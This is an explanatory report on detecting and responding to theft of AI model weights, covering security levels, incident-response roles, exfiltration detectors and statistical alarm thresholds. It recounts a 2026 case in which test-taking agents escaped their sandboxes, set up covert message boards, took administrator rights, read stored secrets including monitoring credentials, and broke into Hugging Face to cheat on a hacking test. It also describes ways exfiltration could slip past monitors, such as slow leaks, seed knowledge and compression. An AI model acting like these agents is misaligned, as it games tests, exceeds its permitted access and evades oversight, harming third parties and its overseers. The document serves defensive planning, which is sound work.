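# Responding to Suspected Theft of AI Model Weights: Options, Authority and Legal Duties

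## Model weights, how they can be stolen, and how security incidents are normally handled

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it acquires in training, when a developer fits the model to huge quantities of text and other data. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The companies that build the most capable models mostly keep the weights secret and monitor the systems that hold them. An alarm is a signal, from a monitor or a person, that someone may be copying the weights. It is a reason to investigate, not proof of theft, but staff must still decide whether to disconnect machines, whom to tell, and what to do if a copy has already been taken. They mostly follow the ordinary practice for handling computer break-ins, which has its own standards and job titles. That practice suits weight theft fairly well, but a few exceptions change the decisions considerably.

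### Why a copy cannot be recalled

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, drew on interviews with about thirty experts, and later work still uses its terms. RAND focused on weights because they contain the results of all the expensive work of building a model. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or part of one. At that rate, $78 million would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Prices have changed since 2024, but a thief still avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations that uses the weights. RAND thought an attacker might be able to infer it from the weights.

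Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. The thief can then run the copy on machines the owner cannot switch off. RAND researcher Sella Nevo describes the consequences in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The developer's monitoring of its customers no longer matters once someone else runs the model, and further training can remove the refusals the developer trained into it. Finding the thief's copy is of limited help because the finder cannot establish that no other copy exists.

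Nevo accepted that newer models reduce a stolen model's value in a race between companies or countries, though a thief might still gain years. Newer models don't remove the risk of misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its owner has released a better one.

Few cases are public. RAND, citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral, counted one leading model that had leaked irreversibly, and arguably a second. Not every leak is a theft, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. A later breach came closer to one. In November 2026, Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, disclosed that intruders had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in some accounts (Claims Journal, 2026, *Nvidia-Backed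 Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*). *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, described the "incomplete models" as incomplete model weights that the intruders had accessed, which doesn't prove that they copied them. The weights could have come from an unfinished training run, in which case a thief could run the model, or they could have been part of a finished file, in which case a thief could probably do little with them.

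### A terabyte and a password

The weights of a leading model take up a terabyte (a trillion bytes) or more. RAND gave this size as a reason why developers can monitor or prevent the copying of weights more easily than the copying of smaller secrets. Over a connection that carries one gigabit per second, a terabyte takes about two and a quarter hours to transfer, while a sixteen-character password, at about sixteen bytes, takes less than a millionth of a second. At a tenth of that speed, the terabyte takes most of a day.

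The size of model weights gives responders some time, but how much depends on how fast data can leave and how soon somebody notices. Developers sell access to their models over the internet, so the machines that hold the weights routinely send out large amounts of data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers a one-terabyte model whose servers send out about a terabyte of data each day. A thief with full control of that traffic could steal the weights in about a day. The paper's detection method would extend that to more than 200 days.

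Attackers often steal credentials before they steal weights. The first Fireworks breach, for example, began with the unauthorised use of internal credentials. An alarm about a stolen password can therefore be the earliest warning that weights are at risk, while they can still be protected.

### What counts as exfiltration

Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of data, in this case weights, out of systems their owner controls. Self-exfiltration is exfiltration by the model itself, without a human directing it. People often confuse both with two other events that call for different responses.

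Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs. The distiller sends questions to the original, much as a customer would, and trains on the answers. This copies the original's abilities, more or less faithfully, without taking its weights. RAND listed distillation among its 38 routes of attack. *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reported that US agencies warned in September 2026 of industrial-scale distillation by six Chinese firms. A developer can respond by closing accounts or limiting queries. Disconnecting the store of weights would not stop distillation unless the developer also stopped serving the model.

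The other is a model that acts outside its test environment while its weights stay where they were. In July 2026 OpenAI models taking a test called ExploitGym gained access to the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, might hold the solutions, and they broke into its servers to cheat, according to OpenAI's statement on the incident. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. As long as a model's weights remain on its developer's machines, the developer can end such activity by stopping those machines, but after a successful exfiltration the other copy would keep running.

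A company can also lose the know-how behind its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that this knowledge, unlike weights, generally can't be isolated as a single digital object. A company can monitor the place where its weights are stored, but its know-how is spread across code, messages and people's memories, and a short conversation may be enough to pass it on.

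### Outsiders, insiders and the model itself

Outsiders who might steal model weights range from hobbyists to national intelligence services, and a developer's defences depend on which of them it expects. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, a tier of the company's safety policy. The standard's scope includes criminal hackers, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and only those state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard against state-level theft.

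Insiders already have some of the access that an outsider would have to gain. Nevo gives the example of a chief executive who grants fifty people full read access to the weights and is 98 per cent sure that each of them will not leak the weights. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 per cent, so the chance of at least one leak is almost two thirds. The 98 per cent is a guess at how well anyone can know a colleague, so the calculation illustrates how small doubts add up but does not measure real leak rates. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

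The third possible thief is the model itself. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) treat models that may try to exfiltrate themselves as "a distinct form of insider threat". They note that defences against such models overlap substantially with defences against states, and their first draft contains no measures specific to this threat.

These categories overlap in practice. An outsider may bribe an employee, or use stolen credentials and appear in the logs as an employee. Whoever receives the alarm will often have to act before knowing which kind of thief is responsible.

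### RAND's security levels

In 2024, RAND defined five security levels based on which attackers a system at each level could probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system could probably stop | A measure that appears at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A log of who had access to sensitive assets |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights stored only on servers, never on staff devices |
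| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Staff work with weights only through software that hinders copying |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in most of their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network |

It is uncertain how much protection the highest levels of this scale provide. RAND claimed only that an SL5 system could plausibly stop such operations, and it judged SL5 unattainable in 2024. Its experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed more at each higher level. A few thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state.

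Work since then has concentrated on the highest level, SL5. The draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues, dated March 2026, assumes an attacker comparable to a thousand experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It is meant to let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Because weights are very large files, the draft makes them harder to steal by keeping them in enclosures that physically cap outgoing data. Any transfer above the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have meanwhile built a parallel five-level scale for algorithmic know-how.

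All of these levels concern prevention. RAND explicitly did not cover planning for the harm after a theft. For response, it asked for little more than basic capabilities at SL1 and rapid-response protocols, with funding, at SL2, so a company handling an actual alarm has to turn to general security practice.

### The NIST guide and its six functions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published guidance on incident handling for many years. The current version is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), usually known as SP 800-61 Revision 3. It is voluntary for private companies.

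The guide separates events from incidents. An event is anything observable that involves computing equipment, such as a login. An incident is an occurrence that actually or imminently endangers, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system, or that breaks security rules or the law. An attempt to copy weights is therefore an incident even before any data has left, and a company doesn't need proof of loss to declare one.

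Revision 2, from August 2012, described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, removal of the cause, and recovery; and review. Nelson and colleagues explain that this suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and narrow in scope, and a separate team could resolve most of them in a day or two. Incidents are now frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months.

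Revision 3 replaces the circle with the six functions of NIST's wider Cybersecurity Framework. "Govern" covers strategy and policy, including who may do what. "Identify" means understanding the organisation's assets and current risks, and "protect" means putting safeguards in place. These three functions replace the old preparation phase and continue all the time. "Detect" means finding and analysing possible attacks, "respond" means acting on an incident, and "recover" means restoring what it damaged. The closing review is now a continuous activity called improvement, which is part of "identify" and draws lessons from all six functions. Companies should share lessons as soon as they learn them, even during an incident.

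Nelson and colleagues left detailed instructions out of the new version because they judged that such instructions change too quickly for a fixed document, so a company must write its own. Many do so as playbooks, which set out the steps for a given type of incident.

### One alarm, from the monitoring desk to the executives

A hypothetical example shows who makes which decisions during a security incident. At 2:10 a.m., an online retailer's monitoring system flags a customer database that has sent 40 gigabytes of data to an unfamiliar address.

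Staff at the monitoring desk, who may work for a contractor, see the alert first. They decide whether it needs a responder by checking for known innocent causes, such as a rescheduled backup. If they find none, they contact the on-call responder, the staff member on duty for such cases.

The responder must determine whether this is an incident and, if so, how severe and urgent it is. The responder declares an incident if the facts meet the company's written criteria. The more immediate decision is whether to cut the server's connection. This would be a form of containment, which means stopping an incident from spreading or continuing before anyone knows its cause. Nelson and colleagues expect a company's policy to state in advance which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment. At this company, the responder is allowed to isolate a single server and does so.

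An incident commander now takes charge and directs the work until the incident is closed. The NIST guide calls this person the "incident lead" and suggests that companies consider appointing one. The commander decides what to examine next, who does it, and whether to expel the intruder at once or watch first, which yields more evidence but gives the intruder time to do more damage. By half past four the commander knows that the transfer used an employee's account. Either somebody stole the employee's credentials or the employee is the thief, and until that is clear the commander shares the investigation's records only with people who need them.

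The security chief decides how many people to assign to the incident and whether to bring in an outside firm. Nelson and colleagues use "escalation" for adding resources or time and "elevation" for involving more senior managers, though people commonly call both escalation. When a request exceeds the security team's authority, the chief takes it to more senior managers.

Lawyers work out which laws and contracts require the company to notify somebody, and when. They also advise on how to keep evidence so that it can be used in a prosecution. Under the guide, the team should consult them before it lets an intruder continue while it watches. If the employee is a suspect, the personnel department also takes part.

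Executives make the decisions that could hurt the whole business. They may have to choose whether to take the shop offline on a trading day, and they approve contact with the police and any public statement. The NIST guide leaves the exact division of these powers to each company, and a small firm may give one person several roles.

Much of this happened at Fireworks. The company found the misuse of its credentials on 6 October 2026, began containment and started to notify customers the next day, according to 林. It replaced credentials, removed unnecessary privileges, isolated affected systems and reported the case to law enforcement. Its first notice stated that it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that intruders came in again on 24 October through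 an outside cloud provider and reached the company's development machines. On 9 November Fireworks published wider findings, which now included the datasets and incomplete models. Nelson and colleagues call the size of an incident one of the hardest things to determine, and Fireworks' first estimate was too low on access to models, which is what matters for weight theft.

### Where weights differ

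Suppose the database in the retail example had been a one-terabyte file of weights, copied out at one gigabit per second. When the alarm sounded, 4 per cent of the file would already have been taken. The rest would have followed by about 4.18, before the commander had traced the account. The outcome would have depended almost entirely on the responder's decision to isolate the server, and every later decision would have concerned either a failed attempt or an irreversible loss.

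Neither stolen weights nor stolen customer records can be recalled. A retailer can make some of the stolen records useless by cancelling passwords and payment cards, but a developer has no comparable way to cancel weights. The "recover" function offers little here because it restores damaged systems from clean backups, and after a theft of weights the owner's model still works and has lost only its secrecy.

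A model's value is also concentrated in one file, so a single successful transfer can take the result of a company's entire investment, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) emphasises. However, a tenth of a set of weights is probably worth very little, whereas a tenth of a customer database is worth roughly a tenth of the whole. Interrupting a transfer of weights, even at a late stage, can therefore still save most of what was at stake, which strengthens the case for acting early on weak evidence.

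The same work warns that a thief could remove the safeguards and redistribute an unrestricted model at scale, and that the people harmed might have no connection to the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that thieves lack the reputational, legal and commercial incentives that lead companies to deploy their models carefully. An executive who weighs the effects of an outage against the company's own loss will overlook harm to people outside the company unless law or company policy requires considering it.

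The harm from a theft depends on the model. If anyone can already download an equally capable one, the theft costs the owner money but changes little for the public. The case for treating weights differently is strongest for models whose abilities are both dangerous and unavailable elsewhere.

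## What an alarm shows, and how much time it leaves

An alarm about model weights raises the probability that someone is stealing them. The size of the increase depends on how often the monitor is wrong and how rare theft is, and a single alarm often adds very little. The faster data can leave, the less time anyone has to investigate.

### From a flag to a confirmed theft

People use the word "alarm" for evidence of very different strength. It helps to separate four grades.

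| Grade | What staff know | What they don't yet know |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | A monitor's score has crossed its threshold | Whether there is an innocent cause |
| Suspected attempt | Staff have checked the usual innocent causes and found none that fits | Whether anyone is trying to take the weights |
| Confirmed attempt | Someone tried to copy the weights without permission | Whether a usable copy got out |
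| Confirmed theft | A usable copy has left the systems its owner controls | Who holds it, and how many more copies exist |

A case can skip grades. If a company's secret model turned up on a public download site, the company would go from no alarm to a confirmed theft.

The grades describe the evidence about the weights, which may be weaker than the evidence of a break-in. In the Fireworks case, the company confirmed the intrusion, but no public evidence shows that the intruders tried to copy the incomplete weights they reportedly reached, so the case is graded as a suspected attempt.

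### Checking a model's replies against a trusted copy

A developer can close or narrow most routes out of a data centre, but it has to let the model's replies out. Rinberg and colleagues built their detector for this route. It relies on a model's output being nearly repeatable. A model chooses each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting number called the seed. When a second, trusted server runs the same model on the same request with the same seed, more than 98 per cent of the tokens are identical. *DiFR*, a companion paper, attributes most of the remaining differences to harmless numerical noise, which arises, for instance, when two machines add the same numbers in a different order and round differently. A server that an intruder had tampered with would produce more differences, or differences that noise is less likely to explain.

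The detector estimates how likely an honest server would have been to produce each token and classes the token as safe, suspicious or dangerous. Rinberg and colleagues tested it on four openly available models with between 3 billion and 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations and replies of up to 500 tokens. They calculated the most information any thief could send undetected, rather than simulating a particular thief. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, this limit was below 0.5 per cent of the information in the outgoing text.

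The false-positive rate, the share of innocent events that a monitor flags, was below 0.01 per cent. The paper omits the per cent sign in one place, which would make the rate one in a hundred, but its plots are in per cent. The plots count tokens, so the detector classed fewer than one honest token in 10,000 as dangerous. This excludes tokens classed as merely suspicious, which made up as much as 0.5 per cent of the total. The low rate also rests on few observations, because each model produced at most 250,000 tokens, and 0.01 per cent of those is 25.

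The ceiling holds only if the trusted server and the logs are intact and the thief cannot predict which replies the developer will check. It doesn't cover other routes, such as backups or a developer's own account. Where it applies, it is a strong result because it doesn't depend on guessing what a thief will try. The ceiling limits how much can leave, but a thief who stays under it may never set off an alarm.

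### Why a fixed threshold eventually fails

Even a rate of one false flag in 10,000 tokens can produce many false flags, because a model produces so many tokens. If the errors were independent, a 500-token reply would have about a 5 per cent chance of containing at least one false flag. In 250 such replies there would be twelve or thirteen false flags on average, and the chance of having none would be about four in a million.

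The false-alarm rate that matters to the person receiving alarms is therefore the rate over a whole monitoring period. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) similarly defines false-alarm risk as the probability that a monitor raises an alarm at any step of a safe sequence.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) measured how quickly false alarms build up. Rinberg and colleagues had left developers to decide how to combine flags, so the paper tested the simplest rule, raising an alarm at the first dangerous token. For each of four models, it resampled honest replies from a common pool to make 1,000 streams of 250 replies. The rule raised a false alarm in 98.4 per cent of the streams for one model and in every stream for the other three.

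A stricter threshold only postpones false alarms. If each honest reply has a fixed chance *p* of setting off the alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* replies is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which approaches 1 as *n* grows, however small *p* is.

The test that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues propose keeps a running score instead. The score starts at 1, and after each reply the monitor multiplies it by

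1 + λ(*A* − *q*).

*A* is 1 if the reply contains a mismatch that noise rarely explains, and 0 if it doesn't. The number *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest replies contain such a mismatch. The monitor sets the stake, λ, before seeing the reply, and λ determines how much that reply can move the score.

Suppose that *q* is 5 per cent and λ is 4. A reply with a telling mismatch multiplies the score by 4.8, and a reply without one multiplies it by 0.8. On honest traffic the average factor is 0.05 × 4.8 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 1, so the score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with one pound and cannot go into debt. However long the monitor runs on honest traffic, the chance that the score ever reaches 200 is at most one in 200. If an intruder's tampering put telling mismatches into half of the replies, the score would typically almost double with each reply and pass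 200 after about eight.

The real test averages seven such scores, each with its own definition of a telling mismatch, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. This gives at most a 0.5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The possibility that the estimates of *q* are too low adds at most another 0.5 per cent, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, however long the test runs.

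None of the honest streams set off this alarm. In every stream with a simulated attacker who did not know the seed, the test caught the attacker, after a median of 6 to 14 replies depending on the model. An attacker who knew the seed was harder to catch. At the fastest leak rate tried, the test caught this attacker in every stream on two models but in at most 1.7 per cent of streams on the other two. Some leaks of a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for all 250 replies. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues note that such rates may be too slow for stealing weights in bulk but not for stealing small secrets. At three hundredths of a bit per token, leaking a sixteen-byte password would take about nine 500-token replies.

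The 1 per cent guarantee has conditions. The monitor learns what is normal during a period when the developer trusts the server, so if an intruder was already there, it would treat the intruder's activity as normal. New hardware, new software or a change in what customers ask may require fresh calibration. The guarantee also covers only one stream, so a developer that monitored 1,000 servers separately could expect up to ten false alarms over the life of the system.

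### What one alarm is worth

If real attacks are rare, most of a good monitor's alarms can still be false. People tend to overlook this, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) gives the example of a small computer network with a million log entries a day and two attacks, each of which leaves traces in ten entries. If a monitor caught every attack and wrongly flagged one innocent entry in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2 per cent would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to respond to them. Missed attacks made much less difference. With the lower false-positive rate, 58 per cent of alarms would still be real even if the monitor caught only 70 per cent of attacks.

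Attempts to steal weights are presumably much rarer than two a day. The following numbers are invented for illustration, since nobody has a reliable figure for how often such attempts happen. A developer's monitor raises one false alarm a day on average. Over 1,000 days there is one real attempt, which the monitor has a 90 per cent chance of catching. The expected number of alarms is then 1,000 false ones and 0.9 real ones, and the probability that any given alarm is real is

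0.9 / (1,000 + 0.9) ≈ 0.09 per cent,

or about one in 1,100.

Now suppose that a second, independent monitor examines the same events. It wrongly flags one innocent event in 1,000 and catches 90 per cent of real attempts. Of the 1,000 false alarms from the first monitor, it would confirm about one. The real attempt would set off both monitors with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. When both have fired, the probability of a real attempt is therefore

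0.81 / (1 + 0.81) ≈ 45 per cent.

Neither monitor alone could give a responder nearly that much confidence. The second check can be manual. For example, a responder can look up whether a colleague had scheduled a large transfer, which is often the easiest check available.

The 45 per cent figure depends heavily on the monitors being independent, meaning that when nothing is wrong, a false alarm from the first does not make one from the second more likely. Two monitors that both compare replies with a trusted copy would not be independent if a software update changed how the servers round numbers, because the update could set off both. If one in ten of the first monitor's false alarms also set off the second, there would be 100 joint false alarms instead of one, and the probability of a real attempt would be only 0.8 per cent. If the second monitor always gave the same result as the first,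 the probability would stay at 0.09 per cent.

Counting how many monitors agree doesn't reveal this problem. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran into it when they combined several classifiers to find the false alarms among warnings about AI agents. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, they point out that agreement cannot expose a bias that all the classifiers share.

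A monitor's silence can also be misleading if it shares a weakness with the monitor that raised the alarm. If the first of two independent monitors fires and the second does not, the probability of a real attempt falls to about one in 11,000, and the responder could reasonably close the case. But if both monitors read the same log and a thief has altered it, the second monitor's silence is not evidence of a false alarm. Monitors that draw on different data, such as network traffic and staff logins, are less likely to fail together. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that their own system could use several trusted servers, run by separate teams in isolated environments.

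Published tests can make monitors look more reliable than they are, because test sets usually contain a much higher proportion of attacks than real life does. Yan and colleagues found that between 39.4 and 57.9 per cent of alarms were false across four combinations of test set and monitor. In ordinary use, where nearly all activity is innocent, the share would be higher. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can predict misconduct by other models, adjusts for this by calculating results as if 8 per cent of cases involved misconduct, a figure based on the rate of malicious requests by users. The rate for weight theft is probably far lower.

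Raising the threshold may not help much either. Yan and colleagues found true and false alarms mixed together across the whole range of the monitors' scores, so no threshold separated them cleanly. Somebody has to investigate each false alarm before dismissing it, and repeated false alarms make people less willing to respond to the next alarm.

Even an alarm with a 0.09 per cent chance of being real is worth checking, because the loss from a real theft would be large and permanent and a quick check takes little effort. Rinberg and colleagues likewise suggest starting with mild measures, such as temporarily limiting output. How likely a theft must be to justify stopping the machines depends on how much a stop would cost.

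### Three speeds of theft

Rinberg and colleagues distinguish thefts too fast for people to stop, thefts that take days to weeks, and thefts that take months to years. An alarm about a very fast theft is useful only if it triggers an automatic response or the responder already has permission to act. If the theft takes days or weeks, an early alarm gives staff time to run a second check and consult others. Over months or years, even weak signals can add up, and the thief has to keep access to the servers throughout.

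A developer can influence which of these it faces by limiting outgoing data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. Strict limits can hurt customers who are waiting for replies. But text generally compresses better than weights do, so a developer that compresses its replies can set a lower limit.

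The detector from Rinberg and colleagues has a similar effect. In their example, a thief is stealing one terabyte of weights, and 1,000 gigabytes of data are sent out each day. The detector limits the thief to 0.5 per cent of that traffic, or 5 gigabytes a day, so the theft takes 200 days instead of one. The paper's figure is "over 200" days because the measured limit was slightly below 0.5 per cent.

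Those 200 days may be an overestimate. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that weights can be compressed 16-fold to 100-fold with little loss, which could cut the time for a theft from 200 days to 12.5 days at 16-fold, or two days at 100-fold. The evidence for leading models is indirect, because the 16-fold result comes from a model with only 1.5 billion weights, although other measurements in the paper suggest that larger models may compress more easily. Even so, a developer that plans its response around 200 days is taking a considerable risk.

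A faster theft is also less likely to be detected. Brown and colleagues assume that a defender has the same chance *p* of detecting the thief each day, so the thief's chance of finishing a theft that takes *T* days is (1 − *p*)^*T*. With an illustrative *p* of 1 per cent, a thief who needs 200 days succeeds about 13 per cent of the time, one who needs twelve and a half days about 88 per cent, and one who needs a single day 99 per cent.

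How long an investigation can take depends on the same figures. A week of checking uses up 3.5 per cent of a 200-day theft and 56 per cent of a 12.5-day theft. If the theft takes one day, the weights are gone six days before the investigation ends. The responder has less time than this if data was already leaving before the alarm. An alarm five days into a 12.5-day theft leaves 7.5 days. A responder who cannot tell when the transfer began should count from the earliest start date consistent with the logs.

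## Who may order the machines stopped

A company can prepare for an alarm by writing down its decision rights, meaning who may order each measure and whose consent they need. A policy might state that the on-call responder may pause any test run without asking anyone, that the incident commander must hear of the pause within fifteen minutes, and that only the commander may restart the run. The rule about restarting is easy to forget, but at OpenAI in July 2026 the decision to restart mattered as much as the decisions not to stop.

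Stopping the machines can mean isolating one server, pausing one test or training run, withdrawing a model from customers, or halting all of a company's training. The costs range from trivial to enormous, so a person allowed to order one of these steps need not be allowed to order the others.

### Four possible decision-makers

The authority to stop the machines could rest with the on-call responder, the incident commander, the company's executives or an automatic cut-off, which is software that stops a machine or closes a connection when a measurement crosses a limit. The times below are rough and vary between companies.

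| Who decides | Time to a decision | Information available | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic cut-off | Seconds | A few measurements, such as the volume of outgoing data | Stops innocent work, or misses a theft that stays under the limit |
| On-call responder | Minutes | The alarm, the logs and the usual innocent causes | Takes a sign of something larger for a minor problem |
| Incident commander | Half an hour to several hours | Findings from several teams | Takes over after a fast theft has finished |
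| Executives | Hours to days | Costs, contracts, legal risks and effects on the public | Waits for certainty, or protects a deadline |

Only an automatic cut-off is quick enough for the fastest thefts. Brown and colleagues achieved 16-fold compression on a small model. At that ratio, a terabyte of weights would take a little over eight minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and the transfer might finish before a responder had read the alarm.

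Automatic measures can also cause accidents. OpenAI reported that during one outage unrelated to theft, a protective circuit breaker had paused some of the scheduling that assigns computing capacity to its models. The pause was part of a chain of events in which automated systems interacted badly, and some customers' requests slowed down or failed for about 30 minutes. A company that lets software stop its machines has to expect some outages like this, but it can limit them by giving the software only narrow powers, such as closing one outgoing connection.

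At the other extreme, executives can weigh things that a responder cannot see, but they need time. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on the most dangerous abilities of its models, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. This procedure suits questions such as whether to continue developing a model. In August 2026, for instance, OpenAI could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The same procedure would probably take too long to stop a theft in progress.

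An incident commander can combine several teams' findings, which a responder usually can't, and can decide without convening the leadership. But there is no commander until somebody declares an incident, so that authority is of no use if the responder dismisses the alarm.

### OpenAI's alarms and decisions, May to July 2026

Decisions about stopping machines are unusually well documented in the case of OpenAI's models, whose escape from their test environment led to the break-in at Hugging Face. The models copied data, source code and credentials from Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes no theft of model weights, although it doesn't expressly rule one out. The case is still relevant to weight theft because a model trying to copy its own weights might set off similar alarms, and the same staff would have to respond to them.

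The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools. They ran in sandboxes, isolated computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet and, in most cases, apart from one another. An internal service supplied them with software packages. During training in May, agents began to leave notes for one another on this service, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. Around that time an internal team noticed an agent using the improvised message board, as well as internet access that the rules did not allow. OpenAI's account mentions no decision to stop the work.

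On 27 June a security monitor raised an alarm about scanning activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. They had confirmed that the activity was real and understood much of it, but they seem not to have discovered that agents had gained administrator rights over the package service the day before.

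The agents' heavy use of the service made it crash late on 4 July. On 5 July responders investigated again, found the administrator-level intrusion and opened a security incident. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running by 1.16 a.m. UTC on 6 July, with the known weakness blocked. The rebuild also happened to erase the message board. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the board or understand what the agents' communication meant, so they had little reason to look beyond the damaged service to the models' behaviour. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

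Agents were back on the internet six minutes after midnight on 8 July, and they had a new message board by that afternoon. About 1,200 of them used it over the following days, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped it without OpenAI's help, and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were responsible until about a week after the break-in (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

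The alarm that finally led to a stop came at 12.03 p.m. on 19 July and concerned unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 5.37 p.m., five hours and 34 minutes later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of a machine that hosted the package service, and created an administrator account. The secrets included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked the test company-wide. It also found evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which it then informed. It made its involvement public on 21 July.

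The stop widened over the following days. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of research models involved, and OpenAI had locked down the weights. On 25 July it ended all training and inference (the running of a trained model) for the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July staff shut down another version from the same family that they had overlooked. They moved the family's weights to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations, and began changing the encryption keys. OpenAI needed ten days after the alarm to find and stop everything, even though by then nobody was arguing against a stop.

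Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, attributes the decisive mistake mainly to the teams that saw agents communicating and neither stopped them nor informed senior decision-makers. Mowshowitz also noticed a difference between two accounts OpenAI published on the same day. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should have". "Should have" fits the evidence better, at least for 27 June, when responders already had the main facts.

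A stop on 27 June would have come two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but might not have prevented it. The hacking tests did pause in early July, and agents were online again within a day of the restart. A pause only gives staff time, and OpenAI's staff used it to repair a service without finding out why so many agents had been attacking it. If the team that noticed the message board in May had been able to object to the restart, the leaders would at least have known about the board before they restarted the tests.

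### The rules OpenAI has adopted since

Before the incident, OpenAI's published rules were vague about who could stop a run. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents. Its passage on safety incidents makes response teams responsible for containing an incident "if necessary" but doesn't name a role that may halt a test or training run. Agents attacking OpenAI's own network could fall under either plan. OpenAI now acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories, and it is adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its safety plan.

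The new rules in the August report depend on monitors that check the models' actions and their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying. For the most severe alarms, such as a breach of an important security boundary, the system pages staff at any hour, and they may end the experiments concerned. If the safety, security and research teams cannot show conclusively that the alarm is false within 30 minutes of the page, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody answered the page within a short time.

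Permission to stop would probably not have changed much on 27 June, because the staff on call thought a stop was unnecessary. An expectation that they pause might have made a difference, because they would then have had to ask whether they could show that the alarm was false, rather than whether the evidence required a stop. They could not have shown that it was false, because it was correct. But a responder who takes "false" to mean "harmless" could still let the run continue.

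If responders had paused the tests 30 minutes after the alarm on 19 July, the pause would have come at 12.33 p.m., more than two hours before OpenAI says the 956 secrets were read. If the notification had also taken the full 30 minutes, the pause would have come at 1.03 p.m., still before the reading.

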